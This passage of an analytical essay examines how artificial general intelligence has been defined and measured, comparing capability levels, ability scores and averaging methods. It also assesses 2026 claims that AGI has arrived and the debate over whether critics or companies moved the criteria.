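| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
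| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called these chatbots "Emerging AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that systems from around 2024 were still at that level.

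People who use "AGI" differently can place their definitions on the same scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the first large language models were AGI, means Level 1. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, is close to Level 2. The two can then agree about what a chatbot can do even if they disagree about whether to call it AGI. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter to Level 4, which seems too high, because a system that was better than 60% of professionals at every job would outperform most of the people doing that work but would only be at Level 2.

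A separate scale for autonomy describes how people use a system. At the lower levels, the AI is a tool or a "consultant" that summarizes documents on request. Above those, it is a collaborator, then an expert that leads the work, and finally a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a learner taking a driving test would have to drive without help. Under this scheme, a company that insists on approving everything its model does hasn't lowered the model's level of AGI, though the same policy might disqualify it as AGI under OpenAI's charter.

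Aguilera Briones thinks the levels make it harder to move the goalposts in one step, but points out that they have no fixed procedure for revision and that the choice of tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote them. A more basic difficulty is that Morris and colleagues supplied no tests. They left open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass. Until someone decides, people can argue about whether a model is "Competent AGI" much as they argued about whether it was AGI.

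### A profile of ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, proposed a method of measurement. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI and to a large sample of people, then report the share of people the AI outperforms in each faculty, without combining the ten results into an overall score.

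Percentiles in this profile aren't comparable with those in the 2023 levels, because the profile's sample represents adults in general, while the levels compare machines with people who have the relevant skill. A machine could write better contracts than the median adult but worse ones than the median lawyer.

Far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024, but it is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. An AI that was above the median in all ten would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

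Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up profiles and published no results for real models. They found large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, Google opened a contest on the data-science site Kaggle for people to build the missing tests.

### The score of Hendrycks and colleagues

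Hendrycks and colleagues had already given real models numerical scores in October 2025. They complained that AGI had become a "constantly moving goalpost" and wanted a fixed definition. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, at the bottom.

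The table shows how two models scored out of ten on each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
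| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
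| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it scored no higher on storing memories or avoiding made-up facts. One of the questions on made-up facts is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two workarounds for poor memory as "capability contortions": putting a whole project's documents into the model's input each time, and letting the model search for facts it can't reliably recall. They argue that these methods give an illusion of generality and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. This fairly describes the models, but it doesn't show that the workarounds must always fail. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that kept good enough notes could score well on memory.

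In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain points for reasoning, because GPT-5 got half marks for working out rules from examples and models have since become very good at ARC puzzles. They could not gain points for mathematics, even by proving a famous conjecture, because GPT-5 already had full marks.

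### Why the average matters

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 81%, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0% because one of the scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores, although they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Their weighting gives speed as many points as reasoning, which is hard to defend except as a way to avoid arguing over the weights. They admit that other weights would be reasonable.

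Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati uses a family of averages, in which s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub> are the ten scores as fractions:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Lower values of p penalize weak abilities more. In the example above, the result falls from 81% to 73% when p is one-half. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, its total in the first version of the scores, to 24%.

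Under this measure, improving the weakest ability raises the score most. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but its score on Fourati's measure would rise much more.

The method has a technical weakness. A single score of zero would make the result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. This raises the geometric mean in the example from 0% to 23%, and using one-thousandth would raise it to 46%. There is no good reason to prefer one small number over another, and GPT-5's 24% depends partly on the choice.

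Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, and takes this as support for the measure. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't test long-term memory, the weakness that most lowered GPT-5's score on the measure, and GPT-6 reached 95% on the puzzles a year later.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, rather than averaging across abilities, and requires a minimum in every family before the system moves up a level. The Metaculus question works similarly and has the same drawback, which is that a system can fail because of one badly chosen test.

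Strict rules like these also give odd results for people. A deaf historian would get zero for auditory processing, and therefore a geometric mean of zero. Henry Molaison, an American who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on an IQ test two years later, above the average of 100. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he needed other people to look after him. Memory is essential for a system that has to work alone for a year, but a mind without it can still have some general intelligence.

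### Do human tests work on machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because people who have the abilities it measures usually have others too. Machines may combine abilities differently, so Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that testers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before relying on them.

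GPT-4's results for reading and writing illustrate the problem. It got full marks for writing but none for a test of letters, with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". A child who couldn't answer these could hardly write an essay, but GPT-4 could, because a language model receives text in chunks that are often whole words rather than as separate letters. The test therefore revealed a real weakness in GPT-4, but a different one from the weakness it would reveal in a child.

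The speed score is also misleading. GPT-5 can write a page in seconds, yet it got three points out of ten, partly because several of the tests involve pictures, sounds or moving a mouse pointer. In one, the task is to make as many circles as possible in twenty seconds. Such a test gives some indication of how quickly a person's brain works, but with a chatbot it may mostly measure how the developers connected the model to a screen.

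Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable defense. They specify tasks instead of relying on one fixed set of questions, so testers can reword a question or write a new one if they suspect a model has memorized the answer. And a machine that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks an ability that people have, whatever the cause. Their score is therefore useful as a checklist of human abilities, but it is weaker evidence that a machine has the same underlying faculties as a person.

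A checklist of human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they expect future machines to have abilities that don't fit their ten faculties. Morris and colleagues imagined a superintelligence that could talk with animals. Such a machine might still be unable to recall a grocery list, and neither a percentile nor a total out of 100 would be a good measure of its intelligence.

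## Has AGI been reached, or have the criteria been moved?

People who say AGI has arrived use very different definitions, and some have given none. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking, and learning quickly and from experience.

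Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 requests it was unlikely to have seen in training, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for scientific diagrams. They concluded that people could reasonably view it as an early but incomplete AGI. It was incomplete because it planned badly and could not learn from experience, and the definition they used includes both abilities.

### Claims based on breadth

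In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the time had already achieved generality, which they saw as the property that mattered. According to Musser, they based this on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow by later standards but general-purpose because it could follow loops and conditional instructions. The comparison is loose because a computer is general-purpose in an exact sense, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant that language models can do many kinds of task reasonably well, which has no exact definition.

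Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a longer case in *Nature* in February 2026. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson explains, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

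Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the expert tier, and that critics were asking more of machines than of people. They argued that people have false memories, much as models make things up. They also argued that needing far more data than a child doesn't make a model less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a single year. The argument about data works if AGI is defined by the abilities a system has, but not under Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires them.

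Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then treat the demand for a body as a bias in favor of humans. Tim Maudlin used a look-up table as a counterexample, much as Block had in 1981. He added that people reasonably infer more from a person's answers than from a machine's, because they know the person produced them in roughly the way they would. That is a good reason to be cautious about machines, but it doesn't show that they lack intelligence.

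*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because an ordinary adult has general intelligence, but no single adult can do almost everything people can do.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that the claim depended on redefining AGI, which had originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. They cited a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. The experiment shows that one impressive ability is poor evidence of others, but this is a weaker objection to a system that can also draft a contract and explain a joke. They also wrote that models struggled with long tasks and had mostly solved obscure mathematical problems with known techniques, but later in 2026 models completed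 software tasks that take skilled people more than a day and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### September 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" on a podcast in March 2026. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that nobody could agree on what that meant. According to Noqta's *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate* (2026), the host had asked how soon an AI could create and run a billion-dollar business. This is at least a criterion, but building such a company also takes luck and timing, and almost no generally intelligent person has done it.

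When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

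Three days later, Huang wrote more bluntly, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Earlier the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for extreme caution and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

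The AGI Society looked for that evidence in a reply on September 10 and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, reported that Brockman had used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which is a definition but not a test. The society therefore checked Astra against a long list of proposed criteria, from Turing's game and the employment test to driving a car. Astra had done extremely well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace test.

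OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The proof is therefore only weak evidence of Astra's abilities, though it is excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build.

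### Four objections

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would count against a claim that Astra is general. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for something meant to be general.

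Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. This is a reasonable ideal for engineers but a strange condition for AGI, because no human could meet it.

Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark comes close to conceding that Astra is human-level AI, since a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would meet most definitions of the term. The complaint about creativity became harder to defend in October, when OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture.

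Huang had not defined AGI, and Marcus criticized him for it within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

By late November, journalists were asking about a post-human singularity, a step beyond AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that it had not arrived, because people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Its evidence includes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proposed theories in physics. Such results belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier, so by that scheme the best systems have at least begun to go beyond the expert tier. They are weaker evidence about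 ordinary tasks, which Walsh had in mind.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus cited ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

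Developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges will decide. The table gives the most relevant evidence so far.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Models can answer questions about video, but knowing when to laugh is hard to score |
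| Discuss the characters and motives in a new novel | Models can take in a whole novel at once, so this is probably within reach |
| Write engaging obituaries without inventing anything | Models write fluently but still make up facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra mastered small, unfamiliar games, but commercial games are far more complicated |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs with cases that chatbots invented, though a system could check each citation |
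| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Claude wrote a compiler about ten times that long, but it had bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No clear evidence, and the verdict depends on taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No clear evidence, and the verdict depends on taste |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science |
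| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested test is 20 papers out of 20 |

Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he must win all the others, including bug-free code, which professional programmers rarely write. At one point forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

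A win for Marcus wouldn't show that AGI is absent, because a typical person would fail at least six of the tasks. The two men themselves describe only four as tasks that people might expect of ordinary adults, while two call for experts and four for the most proficient humans. Forrester similarly complained that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

### The AI effect

The writer Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, she wrote, many critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

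The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reported in Scientific American that a friend made the same charge about present systems, which the friend thought most people in 1995 would have called humanlike or even superhuman. That is probably true, but first impressions are not a reliable standard, since the simple chatbot ELIZA impressed many people in the 1960s.

When people stop accepting a test after a machine passes it, they may be raising the standard so that machines don't meet it. They may also have learned that a machine can pass the test without the ability it was supposed to show. Some of the change in criteria may also have come from companies that lowered the standard or made it vaguer. Comparing what the same people said at different dates helps to distinguish these explanations.

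### Did the critics raise the bar?

Marcus insists that he hasn't moved the criteria. *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* repeats his May 2023 definition of AGI as an intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He says Goertzel and Shane Legg both approved it at the time. He used the same wording around the start of 2025, so his claim is correct as far as the definition is concerned.

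Marcus's examples did become harder. Around 2023, he and Ernest Davis proposed tasks such as following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, and formalizing proofs. The December 2024 list left out cooking, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the bet to depend on robots, and added screenplays, scientific discoveries and prizewinning books. These additions came partly from an essay about matching leading humans, which is a different target. When Marcus used the whole list to answer Huang's claim about AGI, he was in effect asking for more than he had in 2023.

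Goertzel's position has changed less. The book he edited with Pennachin in the early 2000s made self-improvement through experience a condition of AGI, and current models still do little of this. Critics who point to this gap are using a criterion that predates those models.

Enthusiasts account for some of the rise in standards. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. But demanding standards date back decades. In 1970, according to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to joke, fight, grease a car, understand Shakespeare and handle office politics. Nobody has built a machine that can do all of this, so a critic who asks for it today hasn't moved the criteria.

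### Did the old tests turn out to be poor proxies?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that people's conceptions of intelligence change as they see what machines can do. Chess, for example, once seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she added that experts also differ in their conceptions. Many AI researchers think of intelligence as pursuing a goal as effectively as possible, while many who study people and animals see it as a set of abilities tied to a body and a social life. On Mitchell's account, revising a test can be ordinary learning, as when doctors stop diagnosing a disease by a symptom that turns out to have several causes.

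The date of an objection to a test helps show whether critics had learned something about the test or were making excuses after a machine passed it. The following objections came first, so they were not invented to deny a machine's success. Block, French, and Hayes and Ford all published criticisms of the Turing test between 1981 and 1995, decades before GPT-4.5 passed it. Hofstadter warned about the Winograd schemas in 2011, years before any program solved them. The ARC Prize Foundation said before Astra's success that a top score on its games would not prove AGI.

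Hofstadter's change of mind about chess did come after the fact, but he had a good reason, because Deep Blue could do nothing else.

Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He can release new versions of his puzzles without changing this criterion. However, nobody can say when people have searched long enough for such tasks.

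The argument that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence is most convincing for narrow successes. Deep Blue had a shortcut for chess, and the early Winograd programs had one for pronouns. The argument is weaker when closely related models converse, resolve pronouns, write software and prove theorems, since each task would need a different shortcut. People who dismissed the tests one at a time were often right about each one, but they still have to explain why closely related models can do all these things.

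### Did companies lower the bar?

In March 2024, Huang told reporters that his forecast for AGI depended on the definition. If AGI meant software that did very well on a set of tests, such as bar exams and logic tests, perhaps 8% better than most people, he expected it within five years. By that standard, there was a good case for AGI well before Astra. But in September 2026 he didn't mention that criterion or any other, so readers couldn't tell what had arrived.

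Brockman's statements are only months apart. In StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast from April 2026, he expects AGI "within the next couple years". He expects it to still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. At the end of April, according to *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he said OpenAI had a formal definition and that in his view it was "about 80% of the way there". In September he announced the AGI era.

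Astra was a very large advance on the models of April, which could have changed Brockman's mind, but it fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, so it can't yet do almost everything people do on a computer. He had therefore either relaxed his April criterion or relied on a different one. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he told the newsletter Stratechery that Turing had "very smartly sidestepped" the vagueness of intelligence by giving an operational definition. Brockman's own announcement didn't give one, which makes it harder to assess.

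OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Information Age reports that in 2026 he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. This is the clearest case of blurred criteria, because a company can't easily be confident of reaching a target and later find that the target had no clear meaning. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term but doubted that it was irrelevant to OpenAI, which he said needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

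Companies have also made the criteria for AGI stricter when it suited them. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real benchmark. At the time, Microsoft stood to lose rights under its contract with OpenAI if AGI arrived.

The dates don't support Marcus's accusation that OpenAI replaced an older definition based on thinking with one based on paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, five years before the company used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Gubrud had already defined it partly by industrial and military work in 1997. Marcus has a stronger case when he objects to profit as a criterion and to essays that discuss the consequences of AGI without defining it.

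Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people with each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading laboratories are now trying to erase it. He also points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Someone who defined AGI only by breadth, as Agüera y Arcas does, could have declared it reached in 2023 without changing the criteria, but someone using Pennachin and Goertzel's definition still could not.

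Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared the pursuit of AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. A driver who starts far away doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins until they arrive. In the same way, a loose definition of AGI did little harm while the goal was distant. Some of what look like changes to the criteria are people's first attempts to define them precisely.

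### Should researchers drop the term?

In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They think people who use the term seem to want the same thing when they don't. They also think it encourages bad science, because AGI is too poorly specified for anyone to design a good experiment to test for it, and that it lets researchers put off deciding which abilities a system should have and whom it should serve. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

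Other critics focus more on money and power. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them, and that vague promises of abundance help executives avoid accountability. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the vagueness itself attracts investment. A narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or doesn't, whereas the promoters of a broad technology can change the promise after a disappointment. The history of OpenAI's definitions fits this account fairly well. This doesn't mean the technology is empty, since a vague term can also attract investment in systems with real abilities, such as proving theorems.

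Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they point out that people can recognize clear cases without one. A person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Many useful words work this way, including "adult", which needs an exact boundary only when something such as the right to vote depends on it.

"AGI" also marks a real difference between a system that people must rebuild for each new task and one that they can simply ask. Researchers who gave up the term would need another one for that difference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this, because they mainly object to AGI as a research goal, and the term can still be a useful description even if AGI is a poor goal. The term does most harm when someone announces that AGI has arrived without defining it. The AGI Society's response, asking which test the machine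 had passed, addresses this problem without banning the word.
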